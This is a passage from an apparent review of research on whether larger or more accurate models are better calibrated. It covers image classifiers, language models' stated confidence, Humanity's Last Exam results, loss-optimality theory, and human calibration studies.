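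The fitted curves combine results from models of different sizes and test sets of different difficulty, from ordinary photographs to heavily distorted ones, so they don't isolate the effect of size. On ordinary photographs, larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated, but on heavily distorted ones they were better calibrated in most model families.

Minderer and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of accuracy statistically. They fitted a straight line predicting each model's Brier score from its error rate, then compared how far the models lay above or below the line. The differences between families were largely the same as with ECE. This check is useful, but a straight line can't fully remove the effect of accuracy, because the part of the Brier score that depends only on accuracy is a curved function of error rate.

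In practice, the larger models' extra accuracy usually mattered more than their slightly worse ECE. In one comparison, a large BiT model had an error rate 0.08 lower than a small one, but its ECE was 0.009 worse. If a user could reject low-confidence predictions for a fixed penalty, the large model gave a lower total penalty even when the user rejected up to 70% of predictions.

Very small image models show a stronger version of the reverse trend. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, trained 18 sizes of model, five times each, to sort pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into 100 classes. These are four of the eight sizes of their simpler design, ScaleCNN:

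| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 41.7% | 0.013 |
| 307,000 | 66.5% | 0.073 |
| 1.2 million | 71.8% | 0.110 |
| 4.7 million | 75.3% | 0.082 |

The smallest model's mean confidence was 0.425, almost the same as its accuracy. The 1.2-million-parameter model's mean confidence was 0.83, about 0.11 above its accuracy, and that gap accounts for nearly all of its ECE. The larger model had the worse ECE because confidence rose by 0.40 between the two sizes while accuracy rose by only 0.30.

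Alnemari and colleagues attribute the small model's good score to this match of averages. The model had low confidence on most pictures and misclassified more than half of them. A model that reported a confidence of 0.42 for every picture would get a similar ECE, so the researchers warn against concluding that the small model's confidence is accurate at each level.

The small model's average confidence matched its accuracy, which explains why it had a lower ECE than the 1.2-million-parameter model but probably doesn't fully explain how low its ECE was. Its mean confidence was 0.57 when it was right and 0.32 when it was wrong, so its answers must have been spread over several of the 15 groups. Overconfidence in some groups could have offset underconfidence in others, leaving the averages matched, but ECE would then have been high. Even a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of roughly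 0.01 by chance on 10,000 test pictures. The small model's low ECE therefore suggests that its confidence was about right at most levels.

In their other design, MobileNetV2, going from 9.0 million to 19.8 million parameters raised accuracy only from 70.0% to 70.2%, while ECE rose from 0.059 to 0.072. A ScaleCNN model with 680,000 parameters also reached 70.1% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.098. Higher accuracy can't explain the differences in ECE among these three models. Alnemari and colleagues caution that their largest models have far more parameters than training images, so the results for those models partly reflect overfitting.

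### Stated confidence in instruction-tuned models

The confidence that instruction-tuned language models state changes much less with size. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) tested eleven such models on ten question sets, using 17 ways of asking for confidence. The models included Llama 3 at 8B and 70B, Qwen1.5 from 7B to 110B, and three GPT models whose sizes OpenAI has not published.

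Accuracy rose with size, and models of all sizes were overconfident. Yang, Tsai and Yamada attribute most of the improvement in calibration to higher accuracy, though in some families confidence also fell once the models were large enough, which helped. The models known to have at least 70 billion parameters had an ECE of around 0.1. Confidence responded just as weakly to difficulty, staying high on every question set while average accuracy ranged from about 0.5 on the hardest to 0.9 on the easiest.

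The size of the improvement also depended on the prompt. The smaller models did best when simply asked for the probability that their answer was correct. The larger ones did best with a longer prompt that explained what the number should reflect and gave five examples. That prompt brought the larger models' average ECE down to 0.07 but made the smaller models' confidence much less reliable. A size comparison that uses only one prompt could therefore overstate or understate the advantage of larger models.

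The smallest model, Gemma 1.1 2B, had about the same accuracy whatever confidence it stated, and it often copied its confidence from the examples in the prompt. Yang, Tsai and Yamada left it out of their main comparison between small and large models. Even the other models gave most of their answers similar confidence, so the resolution component of the Brier score was generally low.

Shen's explanation was that median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 at every size while accuracy rose towards it. Adding each model's accuracy to its ECE gives a way to check this within each family. The sum is the highest mean confidence the model could have had, and it equals the actual mean confidence if the model was overconfident in every group.

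| Family and questions | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 14B, science | 33.7% → 91.8% | 0.497 → 0.023 | 0.834 → 0.941 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 14B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% → 78.5% | 0.631 → 0.129 | 0.855 → 0.914 |
| Llama 3, 1B → 8B, science | 26.4% → 75.8% | 0.546 → 0.164 | 0.810 → 0.922 |
| Llama 3, 1B → 8B, TruthfulQA | 24.8% → 50.7% | 0.539 → 0.401 | 0.787 → 0.908 |
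| Gemma 3, 1B → 12B, science | 25.5% → 89.2% | 0.687 → 0.068 | 0.942 → 0.960 |
| Gemma 3, 1B → 12B, TruthfulQA | 23.7% → 67.1% | 0.675 → 0.262 | 0.912 → 0.933 |

Shen's explanation fits Gemma 3 very well. Accuracy on the science questions rose by 64 percentage points, while the estimate for mean confidence rose by only 0.02. In the other two families confidence seems to have risen somewhat, by up to about 0.12. (The figures for the smallest Llama model are less certain, because more than a quarter of its responses had no usable confidence.)

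On TruthfulQA, higher accuracy improved calibration, but this rise in confidence cancelled part of the gain. If the largest Qwen2.5 model had kept the smallest one's estimated mean confidence of 0.855, its ECE could have been as low as 0.07 instead of 0.129.

The step from the 1.5B to the 3B Qwen2.5 model is an exception to the trend. Accuracy on the science questions rose from 66.5% to 75.0%, but ECE got slightly worse, from 0.210 to 0.229, probably because mean confidence rose even more, from about 0.88 to 0.98. Differences in confidence within the range of 0.80 to 1.00 can determine which of two similar models has the better ECE, even though that range is small next to a gain of 60 points in accuracy.

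Shen also corrected the models' confidence with *Platt scaling*, which removed most of the size trend in ECE. Platt scaling fits a curve with two adjustable numbers that converts stated confidence into a probability of being correct. Shen fitted it separately for each model and question set, using 200 questions. On the science questions, the smallest Qwen2.5 model's ECE fell from 0.497 to 0.022, and the largest model's rose from 0.023 to 0.033. So most of the difference between them arose because the general level of confidence didn't match accuracy. The correction can't change AUROC, so the largest model's confidence remained somewhat more informative.

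The order of the answers in TruthfulQA could have distorted measured accuracy and, through it, the calibration scores. In the version Shen started with, the correct answer was always the first option, so a model that always chose "A" would have got everything right. If it had also stated a confidence of 0.95 each time, it would have had an excellent ECE of 0.05. Shen shuffled the options before testing, which reduced the accuracy of always choosing "A" to 24.8%.

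### Current models on a very hard exam

Developers rarely publish the sizes of their strongest models, so comparisons among these models have to use capability instead. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard gives accuracy for 55 models and calibration error for nearly all of them. The exam has 2,500 expert-written questions, and models state their confidence with each answer. The calibration error is a *root-mean-square* version of ECE. It squares the gap in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight.

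The models below 5% accuracy have calibration errors of 77 to 89 percentage points, while those above 40% have errors of 20 to 51. We would expect much of this improvement even if confidence had stayed the same. The last column below shows the error each model would have if it reported 92% confidence in every answer.

| Accuracy | Reported calibration error | Error at a constant 92% confidence |
|---|---|---|
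| 2.72% | 89 | 89 |
| 20.32% | 34 | 72 |
| 46.44% | 51 | 46 |
| 46.50% | 20 | 46 |
| 54.80% | 39 | 37 |

The calibration errors of the weakest and strongest models on the leaderboard are almost exactly what they would be if both models had the same confidence. This doesn't prove that they did, but the stronger model's higher accuracy would be enough to explain the difference in error.

Accuracy can't explain why two models that are both about 46.5% accurate have calibration errors of 20 and 51. The model with the error of 20 had a mean confidence of at most 67%. The weakest model on the leaderboard must have had a mean confidence of at least about 75%, because it got so few answers right that its error of 89 would otherwise be impossible. So at least one strong model states lower confidence on average than the weakest one and is also far more accurate.

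The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces part of the February 2026 leaderboard, which includes a similar case. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 45.90% accuracy and a calibration error of 50, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 34.44% accuracy but a slightly lower error of 46. Opus 4.6 probably did better on calibration because it stated lower confidence, at most about 80% on average.

A model's calibration error can fall without its confidence becoming more informative. Scale found that OpenAI's o3 had a calibration error of 34, against 83 for the older o1, and attributed the difference to o3's more evenly spread confidence. But o3 was not significantly better than a random baseline, which had an error of 36. Most models got most of the questions wrong, so they could reduce their error just by stating lower confidence on average.

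The way the organisers chose the questions also affects the comparison. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models of the time failed it (or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance). This kept the accuracy of those models and similar ones low, which made any high confidence look especially bad. The questions weren't chosen for later models' mistakes.

Some of the questions were also faulty, and correcting them shows how much calibration error can fall when accuracy rises but the model stays the same. *HLE-Verified* (2026) compares results on the original exam and a corrected version. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.42% to 48.2%, and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the revised questions alone, accuracy rose from 18.99% to 48.93% and the error fell from 74 to 45. In both cases the error fell by nearly as many points as accuracy rose,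 which suggests that the model's confidence hardly changed.

Other recent tests find large differences in confidence between strong models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the standard condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

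*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.103. At these levels, higher accuracy improves the Brier score, so Opus 4.6 must have won through better confidence estimates. A human tester with only 70.5% accuracy scored 0.105, about half the 0.208 they would have scored by reporting 70.5% confidence on every question.

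A frontier model can still be very overconfident on sufficiently hard problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve* (2026) gave one such model 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model solved nine (10.3%), but its mean stated probability was 61.7%, which gives an ECE of 0.513. Its confidence was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4.8% of the 42 conjectures to which it gave a probability between 0.50 and 0.59, and 37.5% of the eight between 0.80 and 0.89.

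### What a size sweep can't show

Comparing models of different sizes can show whether average confidence changed, if the researchers report it or if ECE is small enough to place it within a narrow range, but not how well calibrated the larger model would be if it were only as accurate as the smaller one.

Suppose a small model has 60% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.80, and a large one has 80% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.85. The small model is overconfident by 0.20 and the large one by only 0.05. On questions hard enough to reduce the large model's accuracy to 60%, its mean confidence might fall to 0.65, which would keep its overconfidence at 0.05. But if its confidence stayed at 0.85, it would be overconfident by 0.25, more than the small model. The original size comparison would give the same results in either case.

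Shen's results allow two rough comparisons between models of different sizes with similar accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B had an ECE of 0.211 and 69.2% accuracy on TruthfulQA, and the 1.5B model had almost the same ECE, 0.210, with 66.5% accuracy on the science questions. In the second comparison, the larger model was much better calibrated. The 14B model had an ECE of 0.129 and 78.5% accuracy on TruthfulQA, while the 3B model had an ECE of 0.229 and 75.0% accuracy on the science questions. Neither comparison settles whether size itself improves calibration, because TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions and may affect confidence differently from ordinary science questions.

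The table shows what changed in each comparison as size increased or, for Humanity's Last Exam, as models became more capable.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues, base models | Rose | Not reported; rose in at least two newer families | Fell |
| Minderer and colleagues, two Vision Transformers | 80.6% → 88.2% | Rose by at least 0.05 | 0.010 → 0.017 |
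| Alnemari and colleagues, 22,000 → 1.2 million parameters | 41.7% → 71.8% | 0.425 → 0.83 | 0.013 → 0.110 |
| Yang, Tsai and Yamada, stated confidence | Rose | Stayed high; fell in some larger models | Fell, mostly through accuracy |
| Shen, stated confidence | Rose | Nearly constant in Gemma 3; probably rose somewhat in Qwen2.5 and Llama | Fell, with one exception in Qwen2.5 |
| Scale Labs, Humanity's Last Exam | 2.7% → 54.8% | Lower in at least one strong model; possibly unchanged in others | 89 → 39, with a low of 20 |

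## Why a weak base model can still be well calibrated

The base models in these comparisons often had low ECEs even though they got many questions wrong. Their training may explain this, because it lowers a model's *log loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Miscalibrated probabilities raise this loss, and correcting them doesn't require knowing more answers. A weak model could therefore be about as well calibrated as a strong one if the correction is easy to learn.

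### What a calibration error costs

Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate the argument with a model that is right on 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. If we count only how it divides its probability between its preferred answer and everything else, its expected loss on those questions is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

With a confidence of 60%, it would be

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

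The correction saves about 0.023 per question, or 3% of this part of the loss, and no other single value would save more.

Confidence here means the total probability of every wording of the answer. To lower it from 70% to 60%, the model has to multiply the probability of each of those wordings by 6/7 and the probability of every other response by 4/3. Its loss then rises by ln(7/6) = 0.154 on the 60% of questions where the preferred answer is right, and falls by ln(4/3) = 0.288 on the other 40%. On average, the loss again falls by 0.023. The preferred answer is still the most probable one, so accuracy stays at 60%.

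A much weaker model can gain just as much from correcting its confidence. If it is right on 20% of the questions where its confidence is 30%, lowering that confidence to 20% reduces its log loss by 0.026 nats per question. It can make this correction without learning the new facts it would need to become more accurate.

Correcting a calibration error reduces the loss by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the error. At a confidence of 62% and an accuracy of 60%, the correction reduces the loss by only 0.0008 per question, about one twenty-seventh as much as in the 70% case. We should therefore expect training to remove large calibration errors but not necessarily small ones.

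### Local loss optimality

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a formal version of this idea, using corrections that replace each confidence level with another, such as turning every 0.7 into 0.6. A model is *locally loss-optimal* for a set of corrections if none of them would lower its expected loss on new data. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal for all corrections of this kind.

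If a model is calibrated, answers with confidence 0.7 are right 70% of the time, and under a proper scoring rule no other number gives those answers a better expected score. If it isn't calibrated, replacing each confidence with the actual frequency of correct answers lowers the loss. Both points hold even when the loss is high, so a weak model can be well calibrated. A much better model may exist, but it would have to use information that the current model's confidence doesn't contain.

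Real neural networks can't make arbitrary corrections, so Błasiok and colleagues also consider only corrections that change gradually with confidence. They measure calibration with the *smooth calibration error*, which replaces the separate groups in ECE with weights that vary gradually. For log loss, they prove that

2 × (smooth calibration error)² ≤ largest possible saving

If no gradual correction reduces the loss by more than 0.0002, the calibration error is at most 0.01. In the example above, the model has 70% confidence on every question and is right on 60%, so its calibration error is 0.1. The formula gives a reduction of at least 0.02, and the actual reduction is 0.023. The converse has also been proved, so a nearly calibrated model has little to gain from these corrections.

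Low loss doesn't guarantee calibration if the model can't represent the correction its probabilities need. One counterexample is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of an outcome. Suppose half the cases belong to class 0, with input values spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half belong to class 1, with values spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1, both classes are equally likely, so the true probability is 0.5. The curve has to rise across that range, so it gives the wrong probabilities there, even when it has the lowest loss any such curve can reach.

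The theorem also concerns loss on new data, which training doesn't always minimise. According to Błasiok and colleagues, developers trained the older, overconfident image classifiers to fit small datasets almost perfectly, so low loss on the training images didn't mean low loss on new ones. Language models train on so much text that the two losses are nearly the same. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of image classifiers often keep training while accuracy improves, even if the loss on new images is rising. This may explain why larger image classifiers sometimes had worse ECEs, a pattern base language models rarely show.

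### What the theory predicts about size

The condition for calibration doesn't include size or accuracy. Size matters only if a model is too small to represent or learn the correction. The theory therefore predicts that calibration might improve with size among very small models but should change little beyond that.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for the best possible network of each size. If that network had a large calibration error that a small extra network could detect, adding the extra network would noticeably lower the squared loss. The lowest achievable loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks grow, so it can drop noticeably only a limited number of times. For most sizes, the best network must therefore be nearly calibrated.

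For a detecting network of k nodes and any positive number α, the calibration error is at most √α at all but (k + 2)/α network sizes. With k = 8 and α = 0.01, the error is at most 0.1 at all but 1,000 sizes, which means the bound holds for at least 99.9% of sizes from one to a million nodes. The theorem doesn't require high accuracy, so the best network's predictions may still be far from the true probabilities. It also doesn't show that ordinary training finds the best network, and the paper warns against reading it that way.

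Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument to the meaning of a written answer, which is harder because a language model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as its eventual answer, the model has to adjust the probabilities of its first token, which might be "Paris", "It's" or "The". It can do this only if it already has a good estimate of how likely its response is to end up meaning "Paris", and that estimate doesn't require information about whether Paris is correct.

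Their explanation has four steps, and they have a complete proof only of the first one in this table.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no remapping of its confidence lowers its log loss. | Proved |
| A trained base model has no easily learned corrections left to make. | Assumed, with partial support from the theorem about the best network of each size |
| The remapping is easy to learn if the model can predict the meaning of its own answer before writing it. | Partly proved: a small addition to such a model can represent the correction, but training might not find it |
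| The test questions resemble the training text closely enough for the argument to apply. | Assumed |

The assumption about test questions excludes some common tests. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, for example, because its questions are about common misconceptions.

The theory gives no reason to expect calibration in models further trained with reinforcement learning, because that training rewards good responses instead of minimising log loss. The same is true when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. On a hard maths problem, the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps.

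### The test on sampled answers

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on four sets of open-ended questions: grade-school maths, maths mostly at competition level, trivia, and factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. They used up to 10,000 questions from each set. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for maths only, after written reasoning. The researchers estimated confidence from the meanings of fifty sampled answers and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

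As the theory predicts, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whether they answered in single words or full sentences, and their calibration error didn't correlate with their accuracy. The weaker models must therefore have had lower confidence, which with this method means that their fifty answers disagreed more often.

Tuned models were usually overconfident. When they were, accuracy made little difference to their expected calibration error (ECE) except by limiting its size, since an overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its share of wrong answers.

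Base models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident on both sets of maths problems because the method grades the most common answer. If thirty of the fifty responses reach the right answer and the other twenty all reach different ones, the method records a correct answer with a confidence of 0.6. A model that did this on every problem would have 100% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.4. In practice, the error tended to fall as accuracy approached 100%, but Nakkiran and colleagues aren't sure this pattern is reliable. At lower accuracy, they saw little correlation between accuracy and calibration error in the underconfident settings either.

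Accuracy stands in for scale in this test because developers often don't publish how they trained their models. The test therefore doesn't compare models of different sizes at the same accuracy. Differences between model families could also have cancelled out an effect of size. But if base models' calibration error fell strongly with either size or accuracy, some correlation should have appeared.

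In a smaller experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether models could predict their own answers. They trained a small set of additional weights for each of five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5B to 14B parameters. Each adapted model had to produce the original model's likely final answers, right or wrong, directly from a grade-school maths problem. When this was easy to learn, the original model was also well calibrated.

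The hard cases were the 0.5B model when it answered in full sentences and every model that wrote out its reasoning. The 0.5B result fits the idea that a model can be too small to make the correction, but it comes from one model on one question set. The link between predictability and calibration is stronger evidence for the theory, because the researchers could measure predictability without knowing the correct answers.

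### Calibration on the next token

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) test more directly whether training leaves easy corrections unmade. They looked for corrections that would lower the log loss of each of 45 base models from four groups (Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi) on recent web text. The corrections could use only the model's probabilities, not the text itself. They fitted each correction on some texts and measured how much it lowered the loss on others.

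A two-parameter correction to the probability of the most likely token never reduced the log loss by more than 0.044%. More flexible corrections, which could change the probabilities of all tokens, reduced it by less than 0.34%. The table gives the reductions for five of the ten Pythia models, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. In these units, the total loss was about 1,280 for the smallest model and 700 for the largest. The last column is for a correction by a small neural network.

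| Pythia model | Saving from correcting the most likely token | Saving from correcting all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.226 | 1.975 |
| 160M | 0.004 | 1.689 |
| 410M | 0.099 | 0.647 |
| 2.8B | 0.131 | 0.354 |
| 12B | 0.310 | 0.570 |

The saving for the most likely token doesn't fall steadily with size, and it is largest for the 12B model. Correcting all tokens helps the smallest models more. The Delphi models show a similar pattern, with the saving falling from 2.1 to 0.4 between 447 million and 9.7 billion parameters. Small models therefore seem to have somewhat worse probabilities for the less likely tokens, but this accounts for very little of their total loss. (The savings are minimum estimates of the miscalibration, because a correction that the researchers didn't try might have saved more.)

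The researchers also trained their own tiny models, which predict text one byte at a time. They estimated how much of the loss a perfect predictor could avoid. A correction removed under 0.7% of that avoidable loss, even for combined predictions from models with fewer than 1 million parameters. Almost all the avoidable loss came from patterns in the text that the models had missed.

ECE for the most likely next token was low in all ten Pythia models, from 14M to 12B parameters. It ranged from 0.436 to 1.642 percentage points, or about 0.004 to 0.016 on the scale used for the other ECEs here. With 92,160 predictions divided into 15 groups of similar size, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.4 points by chance, so the best Pythia model's ECE is close to what we would expect from perfect calibration. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report only the range for Pythia, so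 we can't tell whether ECE fell steadily with size.

They do compare some sizes within the Qwen families:

| Comparison | Change in ECE (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 14B | −0.689 | −0.911 to −0.319 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 72B | −0.764 | −0.948 to −0.396 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B → 72B | −0.074 | −0.294 to +0.157 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B → 14B | −0.247 | −0.420 to +0.107 |

In Qwen2.5, calibration improved with size. Of the seven models, the smallest had the worst ECE, 1.329 points, and the largest had the best, 0.566 points. But 90% of the improvement had occurred by 14B, and the change from 14B to 72B could easily be chance. The evidence for an improvement in Qwen3 is also weak.

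This agrees fairly well with the prediction that calibration changes little with size above some minimum, though the theory doesn't give a value for that minimum. The larger Qwen models also predict text better than the smaller ones, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of size from that of accuracy. The total improvement is less than one percentage point, so there is little to explain.

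### Why long texts are different

Good calibration on each token doesn't guarantee good calibration over a whole page. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study this with a measure based on *entropy*, the average log loss a model would have if its own probabilities were exactly right. They calculate two averages of the negative logarithm of the model's token probabilities, one over text the model generates and one over text written by people:

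entropy calibration error = |entropy per token on generated text − log loss per token on human text|

If entropy is higher than log loss, the model is underconfident, and its text tends to become incoherent. If entropy is lower, the model is overconfident and tends to repeat itself. This comparison doesn't involve counting correct answers, so accuracy in the usual sense can't affect the result.

Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems, with up to 1,024 tokens per sample. Entropy was well above log loss, and the gap grew with the length of the generated text. On articles and stories, the gap grew at a similar rate in large and small models.

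To measure the effect of size, the researchers fitted a power law in which the error is proportional to model size raised to an exponent. An exponent of 0 means the error doesn't change with size, and a more negative exponent means it falls faster as models get larger.

| Text | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
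| Short stories | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Qwen2.5's largest model is 144 times the size of its smallest. That increase would cut the error roughly in half with an exponent of −0.13, and by about 82% with an exponent of −0.35. With an exponent of −0.10, a tenfold reduction in error would require a ten-billion-fold increase in scale.

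The predictions in the table come from a simplified model of how errors build up. A language model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own output, so an unusual token becomes part of the input for the next prediction. In the simplified model, generation goes permanently off course as soon as the language model produces a token that appeared only once in the training data.

A small risk per token adds up over a long text. If the chance of going off course is 0.1% at each token, only 37% of texts are still on course after 1,000 tokens. Halving the risk raises that to 61%, but that 0.05-percentage-point difference per token would be almost impossible to see in next-token ECE.

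More training data reduces this risk slowly because language contains so many rare words. The frequency of a word falls roughly as a power of its rank, so that the word at rank r has a frequency proportional to 1/r^b. Cao and colleagues show that, with m training tokens, the chance of producing a token seen only once is then proportional to

m^(1/b − 1)

They measured b as 1.114 for the stories and 1.5 for the code. Ten times as much data would therefore reduce the risk by about 21% for stories and 54% for code. More data makes some rare words familiar, but it also introduces new ones that appear only once. For the Wikipedia articles, b was 0.918, which gives the slightly positive exponent in the table. The formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary and requires b to be above 1, so this exponent is best read as roughly no improvement with more data.

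The observed exponents are fairly close to the predicted ones, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The theory is also about the amount of data, so it applies to model size only if developers increase the two together. Pythia's developers instead trained every model on about 300 billion tokens. The theory would therefore lead us to expect no improvement with size in that family, which matches the results on articles and stories but not on code.

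Developers can reduce the entropy of generated text by making unlikely tokens even less likely, and instruction tuning has a similar effect. Both raise log loss on human text, and the largest tuned models ended up with entropy that was too low. Cao and colleagues prove that entropy can in principle be corrected without raising log loss. But the correction requires predicting, for every candidate token, how uncertain the rest of the text would become, and they consider their procedure impractical. Since this correction is hard to learn, local loss optimality gives no reason to expect ordinary training to find it.

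### Why other studies found gains from scale

Whether calibration improves with size in the Pythia models depends on how it is measured. An earlier study found that their ECE on MMLU fell steadily with size, even though accuracy stayed near chance. Their next-token ECE on web text was below 1.7 percentage points at every size, and their calibration error on long articles and stories hardly changed with size.

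The MMLU and web-text results are compatible because exam answers make up very little of ordinary text. If one token in 10,000 were the letter of an exam answer and the model's confidence in those letters were off by 30 percentage points, this would add at most 0.003 percentage points to its overall next-token ECE. The error would also add very little to the training loss, so a small model could be poorly calibrated on exam questions but well calibrated on average.

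Nakkiran and colleagues point out that to be calibrated on several kinds of questions at once, a model must recognise which kind it is answering. Larger models may be better at recognising exam questions and adjusting their confidence to them. That could explain why Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice tests, but none of these experiments tests this explanation.

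The web-text and long-text results differ mainly in what the model reads. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that a fully calibrated model's average entropy equals its log loss when both are measured on the same human text. Cao and colleagues measure entropy on text the model has written, where earlier mistakes affect later predictions. A model can therefore assign accurate probabilities to the next word of a newspaper article and still become too uncertain after writing several hundred words of its own.

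The theory doesn't cover the confidence that tuned models state in words, where the size comparisons found much larger improvements. A stated "90%" is generated text, and the training that makes next-token probabilities match their frequencies doesn't make that number match the share of correct answers.

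## Comparisons at equal scores or equal question difficulty

One way to keep accuracy from affecting a comparison is to compare two models that answer the same share of questions correctly. Psychologists tried this with people in the 1970s. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff titled a 1977 article "Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?" A better calibration score among knowledgeable people might mean that they judge their own answers well, or only that they get more questions right.

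### Equal scores in people

Most of the experiments described in *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) used general-knowledge questions with two options. Participants chose the option they thought more likely and gave a probability between 0.5 and 1.0 that it was correct.

The researchers separated the best participants from the worst, and the easy questions from the hard ones. The best participants were underconfident on easy questions, and the worst were overconfident on hard ones. In the other two cases, confidence was close to accuracy. The worst participants got 85% of the easy questions right with a mean confidence of 82%, and the best got 69% of the hard questions right with a mean confidence of 71%.

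Calibration depended heavily on how hard the questions were for the people answering them. Across 16 experiments and parts of experiments, mean confidence rose with the share of correct answers (correlation 0.91), but far too little to match it. The share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 0.65 to 0.86.

Two of the comparisons held scores equal. In one, psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The researchers thought experts might better recognise the limits of their knowledge in their own field. The students got 76% right on both sets, and their calibration was no better on psychology.

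The other comparison was between graduate students and the usual volunteers, who were mostly undergraduates. The researchers chose 73 questions for each group, pairing every question from one group with a question that the other group had answered correctly about as often. The graduate students were slightly better calibrated when they gave probabilities of 0.5 or 1.0, but the difference was small compared with the effect of question difficulty.

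*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* reports that experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment were less overconfident than nonexperts and more confident in their correct answers. But their resolution, which reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was about as low as that of nonexperts. Higher accuracy could explain the lower overconfidence, so this comparison doesn't show whether experts are better calibrated or only more accurate.

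### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists call the pattern in these experiments the *hard-easy effect*: people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When questions have two options, the switch from overconfidence to underconfidence usually happens at about 75% correct.

Some psychologists attribute the effect to biases in how people search their memory or weigh evidence. In 1994 Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu explained it more simply by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) extends this argument and lists several ways noise alone can produce the effect.

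Suppose a person's confidence is right on average but includes random error. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1.0 (certain), the error can only lower confidence when the person is certain and only raise it when the person is guessing. Average confidence is then too low on very easy questions and too high on very hard ones. Juslin and colleagues estimate from their experiments that this error has a standard deviation of about 0.14. That would be enough to make people overconfident by 0.06 when they are right half the time and underconfident by 0.06 when they are always right.

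Noise also matters away from the ends of the scale. If confidence only partly follows accuracy, questions with unusually low accuracy will tend to have confidence closer to its average, because of regression to the mean.

Errors in measuring accuracy also distort measured overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. Suppose a person's true accuracy and mean confidence are both 75% on several sets of questions, but by luck the person gets 80% right on some sets and 70% on others. The person appears underconfident by 5 percentage points on the first group, which looks easier, and overconfident by 5 points on the second, which looks harder. This looks like a perfect hard-easy effect, even though the person is well calibrated on every set.

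Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 of their own results for the limits of the scale and for this double use of accuracy. Before the corrections, overconfidence rose by 0.063 for every 10-percentage-point drop in accuracy. Afterwards it rose by 0.020, and the 95% range included zero. All 17 results came from questions drawn at random from a defined set, such as all the countries in the world, so more of the effect might remain after correction in other kinds of tests.

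The same mistake is easy to make with language models. If a researcher calls a question hard because the tested model got it wrong, accuracy on the hard questions is zero by definition, and even a perfectly calibrated model will look overconfident on them. Difficulty has to be measured independently of the tested model's answers, such as by other test-takers' results or known probabilities.

Equal scores don't guarantee a fair comparison either, if the questions come from different sources. Juslin and colleagues compared randomly drawn question sets with sets that researchers had assembled in other ways, matching them at 65% correct. People were overconfident by 0.05 on the random sets and by 0.10 on the others. One possible reason is that quiz writers like surprising facts. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. A person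 whose usual clues work well in daily life will do badly on such questions without becoming less confident.

TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam also use questions chosen because people or models tend to get them wrong. A model that scores 60% on one of these tests may be more overconfident than one that scores 60% on ordinary exam questions, even if both are equally good at estimating whether their answers are correct.

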